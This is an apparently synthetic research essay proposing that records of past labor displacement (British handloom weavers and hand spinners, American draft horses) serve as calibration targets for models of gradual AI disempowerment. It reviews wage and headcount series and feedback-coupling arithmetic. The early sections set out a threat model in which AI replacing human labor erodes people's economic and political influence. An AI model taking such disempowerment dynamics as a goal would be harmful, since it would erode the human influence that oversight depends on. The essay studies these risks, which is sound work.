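# Past labor displacement as a test for models of AI disempowerment

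## What a historical target is and why disempowerment models need one

Labor displacement is a group's loss of work to a machine or other technology. In nineteenth-century Britain the power loom replaced people who wove cloth by hand at home, and in the twentieth century tractors and trucks replaced horses for hauling. For some of these episodes, historians and economists have measured what the group earned, how many stayed in the work and, occasionally, what the group obtained from the government.

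Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety, the study of how AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, expect AI to take over human work far more widely than any earlier machine did, and expect people to lose income and political influence as a result. A few have built disempowerment models, which are mathematical or computer models in which AI reduces people's economic, political or cultural influence, and losses in one area feed losses in another. Nothing on that scale has happened yet, so nobody can check such a model against the event it describes. Past labor displacement is a smaller event of a related kind, and it left records that a model can be checked against.

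### The gradual disempowerment thesis

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) gave the idea its current name and its fullest statement in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They describe a slow loss of control that requires no seizure of power and no leap in what AI can do. Most accounts of AI catastrophe instead involve a sudden loss of control, in which an AI system or a group of people using one seizes power.

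The disempowerment argument starts with why large institutions serve ordinary people at all. People influence them deliberately by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also serve people as a by-product of depending on them, because economies, states and cultures cannot run without human labor and thought. Firms have to pay workers, who spend their wages on things they want. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP, and labor's share of GDP has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. Governments that depend on taxes have a reason to keep their citizens educated and productive, and they need soldiers and police officers willing to follow orders. Harmful ideologies are limited because they tend to die out along with the communities they ruin.

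If AI does the work instead, these by-product protections weaken. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which are funded largely by oil or similar revenue, as an existing example. Their governments depend less on their citizens and so are freer to ignore them.

The second half of the thesis concerns the links between areas. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profit on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, which can lead to laws that make further replacement easier. These links can also undermine remedies. A state could tax AI profits and distribute the money, but its citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to the state, just as the state itself comes under pressure.

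They also distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live well, even better than before, while their share of economic and political influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs.

A reader can accept all of these mechanisms and still doubt the conclusion, because it depends on how strong the links are. Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote the paper, collected common replies in a follow-up post, *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (2025). One is that total wealth will grow faster than the human share of it shrinks. Another is that more democracy would mostly solve the problem. Both replies depend on the size of the effects involved, which a model could help estimate if its own magnitudes were based on evidence.

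### What a simulation has to contain

To represent the thesis, a simulation must track at least three things about the displaced group over time. The first is what its members earn each year, preferably adjusted for prices. The second is how many of them still do the work. The third is the group's political voice, meaning its influence on government as measured by votes, seats, petitions, protest, and laws or subsidies obtained.

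Income and headcount need separate paths because they can change independently. A trade can keep its members while their pay collapses, for instance if they have nowhere else to go. Its pay can also hold steady while it shrinks, if older workers stay and young people choose other work. Voice is harder to put on a single scale. Petitions and riots show a group's effort, while laws and subsidies show its effect, and a group may petition more because its influence is failing. Winning a subsidy counts as a sign of influence in a historical record, but under Kulveit and colleagues' thesis, living on state support leaves a group with less leverage. A modeler has to decide how to treat subsidies before looking at the data.

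This list has no path for culture, the third system in the thesis. The records of past displacement cover pay, jobs and politics, and contain little that a modeler could use as a yearly measure of cultural influence.

The machine share, the fraction of an industry's output that the new machine produces, drives the three paths and is an assumption of the simulation. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios share the premise of uninterrupted technical progress. Historical data on weavers or horses cannot test that premise for AI, but they can test what a model predicts for people's income, numbers and voice once the machine share has risen by a given amount.

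The last ingredient is the couplings. A coupling is a parameter that says how strongly a change in one area, such as income, moves another, such as political voice. Simple arithmetic shows why so much depends on them. Suppose that a 1 percent fall in a group's income lowers its political voice by κ percent, and that a 1 percent fall in voice, through worse laws and lost protection, lowers its income by a further λ percent. A machine now takes 10 percent off the group's income. Voice falls by 10κ percent, which takes another 10κλ percent off income, which lowers voice again, and so on. Treating the percentages as additive, the total fall in income is

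10 × (1 + κλ + (κλ)² + …) = 10 / (1 − κλ) percent,

as long as κλ is below 1. If both couplings equal 0.8, the group ends up losing about 28 percent of its income. If both equal 0.9, it loses about 53 percent. If their product reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and the group's income falls until something outside the loop stops it. These values are invented, but the pattern holds for any feedback loop of this form: near the threshold, a small error in the couplings separates a bad decade from a collapse. The sign matters as well. If hardship makes people organize and the government gives way, κ is negative and the loop dampens the original loss.

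A full model has more than two couplings. Kulveit and colleagues describe six, one in each direction between economy and state, economy and culture, and state and culture. Simulations with similar couplings already exist, including Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) and *The enrichment paradox* (2026), which couples human skill to the rate at which people delegate tasks to AI.

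### Calibration and targets

Epidemic modelers have faced a similar problem for decades. To project next winter's influenza deaths, a modeler needs the reproduction number, which is how many people one infected person goes on to infect, and the share of infected people who die. Neither is easy to observe directly, so the modeler runs the model on last winter repeatedly, adjusting the two values until the simulated death curve matches the recorded one about as closely as the records allow.

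That procedure is called calibration, which means choosing a model's parameter values so that its output matches measurements. The recorded curve from last winter is the target, a measured trajectory, with its margin of error, that a model must reproduce before anyone trusts its projections. *Calibration of individual-based models to epidemiological data* (Hazelbag, Dushoff and colleagues, 2020) reviews the practice and lists what formal calibration requires besides targets: a method for searching through parameter values, a measure of fit, a rule for which runs come close enough to accept, and a rule for when to stop.

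A target should include its margin of error, because a modeler who ignores it will tune the model to mistakes in the records. The margin also determines how strictly the target can test a model. A review of HIV models, *Incorporating social determinants of health into agent-based models of HIV transmission* (2025), notes that calibration becomes harder and takes more resources as targets become less certain, and that researchers have to combine several sources just to estimate the size of some subgroups. Historians have the same difficulty when they count hand spinners in a period before censuses listed occupations.

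A good fit can also mislead. A thousand deaths could come from 100,000 infections with a death rate of 1 percent or from a million infections with a death rate of 0.1 percent, and we can't tell which from the death count alone. The problem gets worse as a model gains adjustable parameters. Hazelbag and colleagues could count both parameters and targets in 55 published studies of HIV, malaria and tuberculosis, and in 17 of them the parameters appeared to outnumber the targets. Researchers in that field have surveillance systems and a steady supply of data, so someone who models an AI-dominated society with six couplings and no targets is in a much weaker position.

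An uncalibrated disempowerment model can still be useful for demonstrating an idea. *Three questions to ask before using model outputs for decision support* (Grimm, Johnston and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes models built for this purpose from models built to understand a system or to predict it. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, simple models demonstrated that a lower reproduction number would flatten the curve of infections, but they could not show how far social distancing would lower that number. Similarly, an uncalibrated disempowerment model can demonstrate that strong couplings lead to collapse, but it gives no reason to think that the couplings are strong.

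### One number, a trajectory, an order of events

Some historical targets test a model more strictly than others. The least strict is a single number, such as the fall in a trade's headcount over thirty years. A trade that halved in that time could have lost about 2.3 percent of its members every year, or held steady for twenty years and then lost 6.7 percent a year for ten. Retirement could account for much of the slow decline, while the fast one would push many people out in mid-career. A model that matches only the total fall could produce either path.

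Matching the whole trajectory rules out more than matching only the total. *Staying on Track* (2025) illustrates this with a simulated epidemic on a grid, in which sets of runs with similar average total infections followed very different paths. Some of that variation came from chance, because runs with identical parameter values also diverged.

Each historical episode happened only once, so it is hard to tell how much of its course was due to chance. The decline of the British weavers, for example, is a single run with its own wars, harvests and trade slumps. *Improving Policy-Oriented Agent-Based Modeling with History Matching* (2025), a case study on a Covid-19 simulator, contrasts tuning a model's parameters so that its average behavior fits the data with looking for individual runs that could have produced the data. For a historical trade, requiring the average run to follow every bump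 in the wage series would reject sound models, while accepting any model that matches the data in one run by luck would let in poor ones. A reasonable test falls somewhere in between, and how strict to make it is partly a matter of judgment.

The order of events is a third kind of target. Examples include whether pay fell before or after people left the trade, whether protest came while the group was still large, and whether a law that might have helped arrived when few were left to benefit. Order is especially suitable for political voice because it doesn't require a common unit for petitions, seats and statutes. It also helps test a model's couplings, since a model in which lost income drives lost influence should produce the loss of income first.

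The order of events can be misleading, though, when people act on expectations. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people will stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. If the same happened in a past trade, the number of new entrants could have fallen before the machine did much of the work, while people already in the trade carried on as before. The decline would then seem to come before its cause.

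Modelers in other fields already mix these kinds of target. *Temporal plasticity in habitat selection criteria explains patterns of animal dispersal* (2019) checked a simulation against nine patterns from radio-collared animals that researchers had moved to a new area. Seven were numerical estimates, and the other two, which compared males with females, required only a yes or a no. Such loose criteria are useful because, as Grimm and colleagues explain, several weak patterns together can identify a system as well as one strong pattern. Their example is meeting a stranger at an airport, whom you could recognize either from a photograph or from knowing that he is male, wears glasses and carries a red suitcase.

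### Why the couplings have to come from the past

To measure a coupling between two quantities, a researcher needs cases in which one changed a great deal and the other had time to respond. No such cases exist yet for AI. Employment statistics can show early effects on particular occupations, but a link between income and political voice would appear only after people had lost a lot of income and politics had had some years to respond. The deeper dependence of institutions on human labor is even harder to measure. Kulveit and colleagues write that its importance is hard to recognize "because we have never seen its absence", and they note that many of the systems they would like to monitor lack any outside reference point.

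When modelers lack the data they need, they use the closest available. *Cost-effectiveness of human papillomavirus vaccination in Germany* (2017) used figures from other countries where German ones were missing. Data on British weavers or American horses are much further from what a model of AI needs, and the main argument for calibrating to them is that nothing closer exists. Kulveit and colleagues ask for historical analysis of technological transitions. The parallels Douglas proposes in his post are mostly shifts of power among rulers and elites, such as the Meiji Restoration in Japan, the East India Company's rule in India and the decline of the British aristocracy. He does not list displaced workers, although wages and headcounts are easier to turn into targets than the influence of an aristocracy.

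Past automation differed greatly from the AI disempowerment scenario, as Kulveit and colleagues stress, because it took over narrow tasks such as weaving, washing clothes or arithmetic and left people other work to do. Weavers lost work, but their government still needed taxes, soldiers and labor from everyone else. Historical couplings therefore describe one group inside a society that still depended on people, so a model that fails the test teaches us more than one that passes. Suppose a model, run with the machine share of a past industry, predicts that a group loses its political voice within ten years, but records show that the group kept it for fifty. The model's couplings are then too strong for that setting, and its author should explain why AI would make them stronger. A model that reproduces the record could still be wrong about AI, because the record contains no society that could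 do without human labor altogether.

### The cases and their records

No single type of record covers income, numbers and voice equally well, so it helps to sort the cases by the evidence behind them.

British handloom weavers lost their work to the power loom in the nineteenth century, and hand spinners, most of them women, had lost theirs to spinning machines a generation or two earlier. Historians have reconstructed pay and headcounts for both groups from scattered wage records and estimates made at the time. These series can cover long periods, but with wide margins of error.

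Draft horses, which tractors and trucks replaced, appear in livestock counts and price records. A horse has no vote, no savings and no other trade to move into, so the case can't be used to study political voice, but it can show the basic economics of a worker whose value falls toward the cost of keeping it alive and able to work.

The number of farm workers fell over many decades as machines spread through agriculture. Censuses and surveys provide a long record of this number, with comparatively small errors. But census totals do not show whether it fell because farmhands found other jobs or because their children never became farmhands, and censuses taken ten years apart can hide the order of events.

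Automatic switching equipment took over the work of telephone operators, and machines and factories replaced the handwork of English bootmakers. Researchers can study both cases with linked individual records, which follow the same person's occupation through successive censuses. These records can show whether a trade shrank because it pushed out existing workers or because it stopped taking in new ones.

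Comparisons between places can supply something closer to a coupling. If one district adopted a machine and a similar district did not, the difference in unrest or votes estimates the machine's political effect, as long as the districts did not differ in other ways that affect unrest or votes. Records of petitions, elections, statutes and subsidies show how political voice changed over time. They are often precisely dated, so they are useful for testing the order of events, but they are the hardest of these sources to quantify.

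## Reconstructed wages and headcounts: British handloom weavers and hand spinners

To make cotton cloth, spinners twist raw cotton into yarn and weavers turn the yarn into cloth. British inventors mechanized spinning first, from the 1770s, and the cheap yarn created work for people who wove at home on handlooms. Merchants supplied the yarn, collected the cloth and paid by the piece. Power looms in factories then took over the weaving, mostly between 1820 and 1845.

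Nobody counted handloom weavers every year, so historians have estimated their number from cotton imports, loom counts and what witnesses told Parliament. *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen 2017) compiles these estimates for ten benchmark years.

| Year | Machine share of cloth | Power looms | Handloom weavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | – | – | 37,000 |
| 1792 | – | – | 95,000 |
| 1806 | 0% | hundreds | 184,000 |
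| 1812 | 1% | 2,400 | 208,000 |
| 1820 | 10% | 14,150 | 240,000 |
| 1832 | 55% | 100,000 | 227,000 |
| 1835 | 71% | 108,894 | 188,000 |
| 1845 | 95% | 225,000 | 60,000 |
| 1850 | 97% | 249,627 | 43,000 |
| 1860 | 100% | 400,000 | 10,000 |

Between 1820 and 1832 the share of weaving done by machine rose from 10 to 55 percent, but the number of hand weavers fell by only 5 percent because the market for cloth was growing fast enough to keep them busy. If each weaver used 300 lb of yarn a year, as Allen assumes, hand weavers used about 72 million lb in 1820 and 68 million in 1832, while the industry's total rose from about 80 million to about 150 million. After 1832 the number of hand weavers fell quickly, and by 1845 only about a quarter were left.

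### How Allen built the table

To estimate how much yarn was woven each year, Allen converts Britain's raw cotton consumption to yarn, subtracts yarn exports, and assumes that 94 percent of the remainder went into cloth rather than lace or stockings. For 1812 to 1832, he multiplies the number of power looms by an estimate of output per loom and treats the rest of the woven yarn as hand-woven. For later years, he instead multiplies the number of hand weavers by 300 lb of yarn each and attributes the rest to power looms.

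Allen's headcounts from 1806 onward come from the statistician George Henry Wood, who published a study of cotton wages in 1910. For 1780 and 1792, Allen divides the estimate of hand-woven yarn by output per weaver. He again uses 300 lb a year, but 150 lb before 1785, because he assumes that weavers then used linen for the lengthwise threads.

The headcount and the machine share therefore come from separate records only from 1812 to 1832. Before 1806 the headcount is a yarn estimate in different units, and after 1832 the machine share depends on the headcount. Allen reports that his yarn method and Wood's headcounts agree well where they overlap, which is somewhat reassuring. But a modeler who fits both columns for the years after 1832 is partly fitting the same observations twice.

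The assumption that the average weaver used 300 lb a year matters most in the middle of the transition. For 1835, assuming 400 lb lowers the machine share from 71 percent to about 61 percent, and assuming 200 lb raises it to about 81 percent. By 1845 there were so few weavers that the same range of assumptions gives a share of 93 to 97 percent. Allen's figures for a good male weaver working full time imply about 490 lb a year on a standard medium-grade cloth and about 1,300 lb on a coarse calico. An average of 300 lb makes sense for a workforce that included women, children, part-timers and people weaving fine cloth, but that mix could easily have changed over fifty years.

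The change of method also probably accounts for some of the jump in machine share from 55 to 71 percent. Allen's figures imply that output per power loom rose by about half in three years, from roughly 830 lb in 1832 to roughly 1,270 lb in 1835. But he estimates that average loom speed rose by only about a third between 1822 and 1836.

Wood's headcounts also have problems. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024), which reprints them, lists 108,000 weavers for 1788, more than Allen has for 1792, although the trade was growing. It lists exactly 240,000 for every year shown from 1820 to 1831, which looks like an estimate carried forward. It also cites a figure of 250,000 for 1834, while Wood has 213,000 for 1833 and 188,000 for 1835. Wood's peak is probably right to within about a fifth, but the decline could have started several years earlier or later than his figures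 show.

### What weavers earned

Contemporaries left many estimates of weekly earnings, and Wood, the statistician Arthur Bowley and the editors of *Palgrave's Dictionary of Political Economy* collected them, usually recording the pay of a "good" or an "ordinary" worker. In 1998 the economic historian Charles Feinstein joined some of the early figures to Wood's index for later years. Allen uses Feinstein's series and checks it with a calculation:

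weekly income = (price of a piece of cloth − cost of yarn − manufacturer's costs and income) × pieces woven per week

He does this calculation for two kinds of cloth and finds that the results support the contemporary estimates. The calculation assumes a good male weaver who works 47.5 hours a week throughout. Weavers seem to have worked longer as piece rates fell, so the results are closer to a measure of hourly pay than of household earnings.

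In Wood's series, handloom weavers' nominal wages fell from 240 pence (one pound sterling) a week in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830. Cotton factory workers earned 121 pence a week in 1806 and 124 pence in 1820, so weavers went from earning twice as much as factory workers to earning a fifth less in fourteen years.

According to Allen, a weaver around Manchester earned about 70 percent of a building laborer's wage in 1768. From 1793 to 1817, the weavers' "golden age" before their wages fell, their earnings averaged 93 percent more than they would have been at that ratio, which works out to about 1.35 times a building laborer's wage. Allen also writes that weavers in this period earned double or triple what a laborer did, which can be true only for the best years or in comparison with worse-paid laborers such as farmhands.

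Allen also expresses earnings as multiples of subsistence, the cost of the cheapest oat-based diet and other necessities that would keep a family going. A value of 1 means a worker can just afford this basket. Around 1770, weavers, farm laborers and building laborers in Lancashire had similar real earnings. Weavers' earnings then rose steeply and fell back to roughly 1. Farm laborers' real pay changed little over the ninety years to 1860. Building laborers' pay rose steadily, and by mid-century building laborers earned three to four times as much as hand weavers. Allen publishes this series as a graph, so anyone who wants yearly values has to rebuild them from Feinstein's index and a subsistence price index.

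Local records give a sense of the margin of error. Near Colne in Lancashire, a weaving family of six could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814, 23 in 1820 and 12 in 1833. Near Oldham, pay for a 63-hour week fell from 13.75 shillings in 1814 to 9 in 1820 and 4.5 in 1833. By 1820, then, pay had fallen about 55 percent near Colne and 35 percent near Oldham. The 1835 parliamentary committee on weavers' petitions measured pay in food. It put weekly income in 1797–1804 at nearly 27 shillings, which bought 281 lb of food, averaged across flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. By 1818–1825 a week's income bought 103 lb.

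The choice of price index divides historians over British wages in general, but it matters much less for handloom weavers. Between 1815 and 1851, average real wages across the economy rose by 25 percent on Allen's index and by 51 percent on one by the economic historian Gregory Clark. Acemoglu and Johnson plot weavers' real wages using both indices, and they collapse in both cases.

### When the fall happened

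Allen writes that weavers' wages collapsed in the 1820s and that employment collapsed in the 1830s and 1840s. Acemoglu and Johnson date the collapse in real wages earlier, from 1800 to the early 1820s, and estimate that by 1820 weavers earned about a quarter of their peak pay.

The accounts disagree partly because they use different benchmarks. Allen's golden age lasts as long as weavers earned clearly more, relative to building laborers, than they had before, so it can include years when their pay was already falling. Acemoglu and Johnson measure from the peak, which is uncertain. They repeat a suggestion that weavers in the 1780s and 1790s earned 40 shillings for a four-day week, well above the committee's figure of 27 shillings for the years around 1800.

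Even so, the two dates for the collapse in pay do not fully agree. In Wood's series, most of the fall had happened by 1820. The further drop from 99 to 75 pence in the 1820s was serious for people that poor, and the decade was worse in Colne, where family earnings fell by about two-fifths. But the machine share rose from 0 to 10 percent before 1820 and from 10 to around 50 percent in the 1820s, so a model that predicts the fall in pay from the machine share would need very different parameters depending on when most of the collapse happened. More of the wage data supports the earlier date.

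### Why pay fell

Wood's estimate of handloom weavers' weekly wage fell by 165 pence between 1806 and 1830. Of that fall, 141 pence came by 1820, when power looms wove a tenth of the cloth. On these figures, the power loom can't easily explain the fall.

One alternative is that too many people took up weaving. Acemoglu and Johnson describe a trade that was easy to learn, needed little equipment and attracted thousands of newcomers, including former spinners. The number of weavers rose by 30 percent between 1806 and 1820 while their pay fell by 59 percent. If machines had simply been taking work away, we would expect both to fall. Instead, the supply of weavers seems to have grown faster than the demand for them. Migrants into the cotton districts would have added to the supply, though neither Allen nor Acemoglu and Johnson separate them from local recruits.

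How much this explains depends on how scarce the weavers' skill was. Allen treats golden-age pay as a return on a scarce skill. High pay could have lasted until a machine replaced the skill if newcomers needed years to learn it, but it would have ended without any machine if they could learn it in months. Acemoglu and Johnson call the weavers skilled artisans in one place but say in another that the work generally needed little skill.

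The end of the Napoleonic Wars could also have lowered weavers' pay, by sending soldiers home to look for work and by disrupting wartime trade. Near Colne, family earnings fell from 52 shillings in 1814 to 34 in 1815 and 27 in 1816, the steepest drop in the series, when Britain probably had only a few thousand power looms. 1814 may have been an unusually good year, which would make the drop look larger than it was. Peace can't account for the whole fall in pay, because rates for weaving muslin at Bolton had been dropping since about 1800 and pay never recovered after the postwar slump.

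Machinery could have lowered hand weavers' wages even while its share was small. A manufacturer who can get calico woven by power has no reason to pay hand weavers more than the machine would cost him, so a few looms could hold down the rate for a whole class of cloth. This works only for cloth that the machine can weave, and only to the extent that the machine is cheaper. Early power looms wove coarse calicos and, by about 1820, medium grades, so they can hardly have lowered the rate for fine muslin in the first decade of the century. In Allen's cost model, the looms of about 1803 were only slightly cheaper than hand weavers on golden-age pay, so competition from them is unlikely to have halved that pay.

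The evidence that machinery lowered weavers' pay is much stronger after 1820. The number of weavers had stopped growing, power looms increased sevenfold in twelve years, and pay kept falling. A reasonable reading is that crowding and the postwar slump caused much of the fall before 1820, and that the power loom then kept pay from recovering, pushed it toward subsistence and finally ended the trade. None of these works estimates how much each cause contributed, so the shares are a matter of judgment.

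The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*, a summary of Acemoglu and Johnson's research from May 2026, is less cautious and attributes the wage collapse directly to the power loom's spread between 1800 and 1820. Allen's table, which shows power looms making no measurable share of cloth in 1806 and 1 percent in 1812, gives little support for that.

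### New tasks and worker power

Acemoglu and Johnson are more persuasive on why weavers had nowhere better to go. A machine can raise output per worker while lowering the value of an additional worker to an employer, which is what determines hiring and pay. Workers gain from automation when the industry or its neighbors grow enough to need more people, or when new tasks appear that only people can do. Mechanized spinning increased the demand for weavers by making yarn cheap, but when weaving was mechanized, spinning already had been, and tending and repairing looms employed few people. In 1820, factories had about 11,000 workers in weaving, compared with 240,000 weavers working at home. Acemoglu and Johnson date the first substantial new tasks to the railways of the 1830s and say such tasks became widespread after 1850.

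They think this experience may have changed the mind of David Ricardo, the leading economist of the time. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor, but in 1821 he withdrew that opinion in a new chapter of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*.

Their other explanation is that workers lacked power. The law stopped them from bargaining collectively, fewer than a tenth of adult men could vote before 1832, and factory owners informally agreed not to hire workers who quit another local employer. Pay for cotton factory workers barely moved between 1806 and 1820, while productivity grew quickly. Average weekly pay in the industry, counting both factory and handloom workers, fell from 200 pence to 108.

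Weak bargaining power explains the factory workers' case better than the weavers'. Weavers had no vote and no right to bargain during the golden age either, but they still earned well because manufacturers were competing for them. Their bargaining power was weak before, during and after the fall in pay, so it can't explain the timing. It may explain why pay stayed so low afterwards and why weavers got so little help.

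Scholars also disagree about why the weavers were slow to leave their trade. The historian David Landes attributed it to the stubbornness of men who would not trade their independence for factory discipline. Acemoglu and Johnson accept that as part of the answer, but point out that cotton factories did not grow fast enough before the 1820s to employ many weavers and that Lancashire had no other booming industry. Mill owners also preferred women for the power looms because they could pay them less than male hand weavers. A model would count independence as partly offsetting the weavers' lost income if they stayed by preference, but not if they stayed for lack of other jobs.

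### Living standards in the cotton districts

Counting only factory workers overstates living standards in the cotton industry. Brown (1990), in *The Condition of England and the Standard of Living*, studied the industry in northwest England from 1806 to 1850. He used 1835 earnings data from power-loom factories to estimate how much extra employers had to pay workers to live in towns with high rents and bad sanitation. Because that extra pay only made up for worse conditions, he subtracted it, which removed up to a quarter of the gains in factory workers' living standards by 1850.

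When he added the handloom weavers, any improvement for the industry's workers as a whole appeared only in the 1840s. Some of that improvement may reflect the fall in the number of weavers, which dropped by more than two-thirds between 1835 and 1845. An industry's average rises when its poorest group shrinks, even if nobody in the group earns more. The average also leaves out workers who had left the industry.

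One wage series that Brown took from Wood relies on Manchester figures before 1833 and assumes that the pay gap between southeastern and northeastern Lancashire was the same from 1806 to 1833. Weavers told Parliament that their work expenses took a larger share of gross earnings in 1833 than in 1814. If so, gross figures understate the fall in their net earnings.

### Hand spinners

Spinning machines had displaced a much larger group a generation earlier. Before the 1770s, women and children spun nearly all of Britain's wool, flax and cotton yarn by hand, usually at home. The historian Craig Muldrew estimated that more than a million of them were spinning by 1750. *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, by Humphries and Schneider, gives a range of 1.18 to 1.38 million for the 1770s, calculated from the supply of fiber and the amount one spinner could process.

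These figures count people who spun, so they are an upper limit on the number who lost the work. Like Allen's early headcounts of weavers, they depend on an assumed output per worker, and a lower assumed output gives more spinners for the same yarn. They also don't account for hours. If the typical spinner worked 40 percent of full time, as Allen assumes, 1.2 to 1.4 million spinners did the work of about half a million full-time workers. There is no yearly series for the decline, so the number of spinners can't be tracked over time the way the number of weavers can.

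It is not clear how many spinners found other work. Acemoglu and Johnson quote the historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, who thought that the growth of trade, particularly weaving, soon absorbed any surplus labor from spinning. That is hard to accept for the whole country. Weaving gained about 200,000 workers between 1780 and 1820, and cotton spinning factories employed 115,000 people in 1820. Together those jobs could have employed only about a quarter as many people as had spun in the 1770s, though many of the spinners had worked part-time. The jobs were also concentrated in the cotton districts, while spinners lived all over England. In the 1820s the journalist William Cobbett described a Gloucestershire village where women and girls no longer spun for the Witney blanket makers. Allen calls the spinners the first case of mass technological unemployment, and he blames the loss of their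 income for much of the rural poverty of the late eighteenth century.

The long argument over hand spinners' wages began with the question of why Britain industrialized first. Allen holds that it did so because its labor was expensive, which made machines worth inventing. For spinners, he used a series of daily earnings that rises from 2.25 pence in 1589 to 6 in 1700, 8 in 1750 and 12 in 1770–74, just after the first spinning machines appeared, then falls to 5 by 1795–1803. The earlier figures came from Muldrew, who had relied heavily on pamphlets and on observers who took sides in debates about the wool trade.

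Humphries and Schneider used account books, workhouse records and spinning schools to gather 2,554 wage observations from the late sixteenth to the early nineteenth century. Most of the spinners earned 3 to 4 pence a day. Wages rose by about 0.3 percent a year, far too slowly to produce Allen's peak. Holding the fiber, the year and the kind of worker constant, they also found that pay in account books was about a third lower than pay reported by outside commentators.

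The key question is how much a woman could spin. Many historians had assumed that she could spin a pound of fiber a day, but in the records that Humphries and Schneider used, averages mostly fell between 1 and 3.5 lb a week. For example, a cashbook of the Essex clothier Thomas Griggs shows that a Widow Watson returned 63 lb of yarn over 32 weeks in 1758–59. At the rate of about 7 pence a pound that Griggs often paid in practice, she would have earned a little over 2 pence a day.

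In *Spinning their Wheels*, Allen (2018) replied that nobody knows how many hours the spinners worked. Recorded earnings in the 1750s range from 0.2 to 16 pence a day, which he thinks must partly reflect differences in hours. He added that workhouses and spinning schools selected people who were poor or still learning, and that there are only 60 observations for wool from 1570 to 1730. He also said he had never claimed that the typical spinner earned 8 pence a day. A spinner working 40 percent of full time would have earned 3.2 pence, close to what Humphries and Schneider found after 1730. To check the assumption that a full-time spinner produced a pound of yarn a day, he used an 1823 account of cotton spinning costs in 1760 and an 1899 US government study of hand and machine production. They imply 1.09 and 1.15 days of spinning per pound.

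Humphries and Schneider responded in *Losing the Thread* with more than 1,500 additional observations, which again showed low pay. They argued that poor women with few other sources of income would not have chosen to work only two days in five, and that many spun full time when fiber was available and did other work when it was not. They also questioned the 1823 account, whose author gave no source for costs from sixty years earlier.

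Allen and his critics, Humphries and Schneider, agree that the typical spinner took home 3 to 4 pence a day in the half-century before the machines arrived, which gives models of household income a usable starting level. Their estimates of pay for a full day's work differ by a factor of two or more, and the size of the later fall is just as uncertain. Allen's original series falls by 58 percent, from 12 pence to 5. His 2018 reply omits the 12 pence figure, and the fall from the remaining 8 pence is 38 percent. Humphries and Schneider found only one observation to support the 12 pence figure, in the agricultural writer Arthur Young's notes from his travels in the north of England in 1770.

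## Livestock counts and prices: the draft horse

The US census counted horses and mules directly every ten years from 1840, so their numbers are more reliable than those for British weavers. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) later published yearly estimates. The animals pulled plows, wagons and harvesting machines until tractors and trucks could do the same work.

Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, puts the number of these animals on American farms at almost 26 million in 1920 and under 3.4 million in 1958. The number fell by 44 percent from 1920 to 1940, by about 46 percent from 1940 to 1950, and by 57 percent from 1950 to 1958. The exit rate, which is the yearly proportional fall in a displaced group's numbers, was about 3 percent in the first period, 6 percent in the second, and 10 percent in the third.

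The table combines Csorba's counts with tractor figures that Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, compiled mostly from census reports.

| Year | Horses and mules on farms | Farms with horses or mules | Farms with tractors | Tractors' share of pulling power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | almost 26 million | about 93% | 4% | 11% |
| 1930 | 19.1 million | 80% | 14% | 40% |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | 72% | 23% | 65% |
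| 1950 | 7.8 million | 54% | 47% | 88% |
| 1958–60 | 3.3 million | 31% | 72% | 97% |

The last column comes closest to showing the machine share, but it measures capacity rather than output. Farms had more than four times as much pulling power in 1960 as in 1910, so tractors added to the total power as well as replacing horses. The area of harvested cropland stayed roughly constant, however, which helps explain why horses did worse than weavers, whose numbers held up for a while because people bought more cloth. The number of horses and mules had already fallen by about a quarter when tractors supplied 40 percent of the power.

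The farm counts are fairly accurate. USDA's *Horses and Mules*, a table of agricultural census results, gives 11.6 million animals for January 1945, about 3 percent below Csorba's figure. The two sources differ by about 2 percent for 1950, when the census came three months later and there were fewer animals. USDA stopped collecting the yearly data after 1960, according to Marketplace (2013).

More seriously, these counts leave out animals that worked in towns and mines. Olmstead and Rhode cite estimates that their number fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925. If the last two estimates are comparable, the exit rate for these animals in the early 1920s was almost 30 percent a year, about ten times the rate on farms. The date of the peak also depends on which animals one counts. The farm total peaked in 1918, at 26.7 million, but the number of animals old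 enough to work, those aged three and over, didn't peak until 1923.

### Growth before the tractor

Several earlier inventions might have replaced horses but did not. As railways spread across the country, the number of horses and mules on American farms grew fivefold, from 4.3 million in 1840 to 12.2 million in 1880 and 21.5 million in 1900, according to census figures in USDA's *Horses, Mules, and Motor Vehicles* (1925).

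*Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay on what horses can teach us about AI and jobs, explains how a machine can take over part of an animal's work and still raise the demand for it. A horse towing a canal boat could move about 50 times as much as a horse pulling a cart, so when canals spread in England after 1750, some people expected transport to need far fewer horses. But cheaper transport led people to ship many more goods. Railways replaced horses more directly. The number of coaches running between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 a day in early 1830 to one by 1833. But horses still carried passengers and freight to and from the stations, and the number of horses in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

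The railway evidence is stronger than the canal evidence, since the essay concedes that it is hard to say whether the canal routes employed more horses than before. In the United States, much of the growth in animal numbers came from the spread of farming. Improved land per work animal rose from 17 acres in 1850 to 23 in 1900, according to USDA figures, so the number of animals grew more slowly than farmland. Railways helped farmers reach new land and markets, but the counts can't separate that effect from the rest of westward expansion.

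### Prices, feed and farms that kept both

Price records are weaker than headcounts. *Number and Farm Value of Farm Animals in the United States, 1867-1907* (Clark 1908) gives yearly average prices by state for the period before tractors. USDA's statisticians admitted in 1925 that they had trouble finding satisfactory prices for the years when motor vehicles spread, partly because the grades that markets quoted had changed.

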